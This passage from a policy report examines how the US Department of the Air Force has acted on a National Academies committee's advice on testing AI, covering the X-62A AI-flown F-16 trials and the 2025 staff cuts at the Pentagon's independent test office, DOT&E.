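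The DAF could reduce these problems by giving the champion power over money, data standards and training, while leaving the final operational judgement to independent testers. The National Academies committee left such choices open, taking no position on the champion's title or location and acknowledging that the Air Force and the Space Force might benefit from separate champions.

### What the Air Force has done since

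It is unclear whether the DAF ever appointed a champion. Two senior posts resemble the role without matching it. One is the department's chief data and AI officer. Hansen, in *Air Force Names Col. Bryan Sparkman Deputy CDAO*, dates that office to 2017 and its responsibility for AI to 2021, so both predate the committee's report. The committee also advised against combining this job with the champion's, because the champion needs specialist knowledge of testing.

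The other is a chief modernization officer, a role the Air Force announced on 1 April 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Nominates First-Ever Chief Modernization Officer* lists four areas of responsibility: force design, mission integration, capability development and requirements, and investment priorities. The officer could fund test equipment early in a programme, but testing is not one of the four areas.

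Progress on the workforce is clearer. In *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce*, the Department of the Air Force announced a plan to recruit, train and keep AI specialists. The announcement is undated but refers to the Department of War's AI strategy, released in January 2026. The plan calls for basic AI knowledge for all personnel, and for proof of skill beyond course attendance from people who hold or apply for AI jobs. It also proposes a career path that lets technical experts advance without becoming managers.

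These measures resemble Recommendations 4-6 and 4-7, but there is no sign that the committee's advice caused them. The Department of the Air Force credits the Department of War's strategy and mentions neither the committee nor testers. Other training began too early to have resulted from the advice, because the Defense Acquisition University was already introducing a credential in testing AI when the committee wrote its report.

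In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the CDAO, which supplied many of the test tools, under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also oversees developmental testing. The move could help make those tools standard practice. But Hegseth has since ordered the CDAO to report on how fast AI projects deploy, so its staff may have to divide their attention between test tools and deployment.

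GAO reviewed the Pentagon's wider plans to modernise testing in December 2025 and found that they shared an emphasis on digital engineering tools and highly skilled staff. The committee's advice also prioritises these, but GAO was examining weapons in general, and the plans don't show whether anyone has built the tools or hired the staff. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to MeriTalk.

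### Flight tests of AI-controlled aircraft

The X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base, is a more concrete example of what the DAF can test. DARPA reported in April 2024 that AI had flown it in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, with safety pilots on board the X-62A. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Nearly all of this work came before the committee published its report, so the advice can't have caused it.

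The project showed that testers and developers could work closely together, put AI in control of a fighter and revise the software quickly between flights, which is much of what the committee means by continuous testing.

The 21 flights did not produce enough evidence to show that such an aircraft would be reliable without a safety pilot. If every flight had succeeded and counted as one independent trial, the results would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate was at least about 87 per cent. Ten independent, successful dogfights per flight would raise that minimum to 98.6 per cent, but only if the software had stayed the same throughout, and it changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

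At the same pace, 299 flights would take about 12 years, which shows why the committee wants simulators and shared data as well as aircraft. This isn't an estimate of the DAF's maximum capacity, because the X-62A was a research project and its team wasn't trying to fly as often as possible.

### The cuts at DOT&E

The largest documented change in test oversight since 2023 came on 27 May 2025, when Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff, five months after the office's binding manual on AI testing took effect. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. He believed these functions made it harder to get the best systems to the forces quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's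 *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

DefenseScoop reported that the memo limited DOT&E to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. GAO later published the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, naval, land and space warfare | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
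| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the earlier workforce differ. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians before the cut, while members of Congress, citing GAO's briefing slides, put the number of authorised posts at 126. The counts may differ in whether they include vacant posts or administrative staff.

DOT&E also reduced the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole reduction. The work per person still rose. Each post in the four warfare areas covered about four programmes before the cut, ten in June 2025 and six in January 2026.

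Critics objected from the start. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Hegseth in a letter to reverse the decision, which she said would lead to deaths and waste money (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the watchdog group POGO questioned how the office could meet its legal duties without the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

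GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said the job losses made it more likely that weapons would reach the forces with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Most of this evidence comes from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and it describes a risk rather than a count of faulty weapons. The services still run their own operational tests, but with less independent checking, a commander may receive the missile-warning sensor without knowing that it fails over snow.

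GAO's findings cover weapons in general, so any effect on AI must be inferred. AI testing is probably more exposed than most because it requires scarce expertise and repeated checks after fielding. Many AI projects also fall outside the major programmes that the law requires DOT&E to oversee. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). DOT&E staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some tests.

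The reorganisation also affected test data. Work stopped on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the office's data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository. The August 2026 letter also complained that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July. Losing such records makes it harder to build the shared test history that Heather Frase recommended to the Army.

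Congress has tried to protect DOT&E. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Congress also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing the year's spending law, but the Pentagon had not submitted one by May 2026, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). In June, DOT&E was still analysing whether it had enough staff for its workload.
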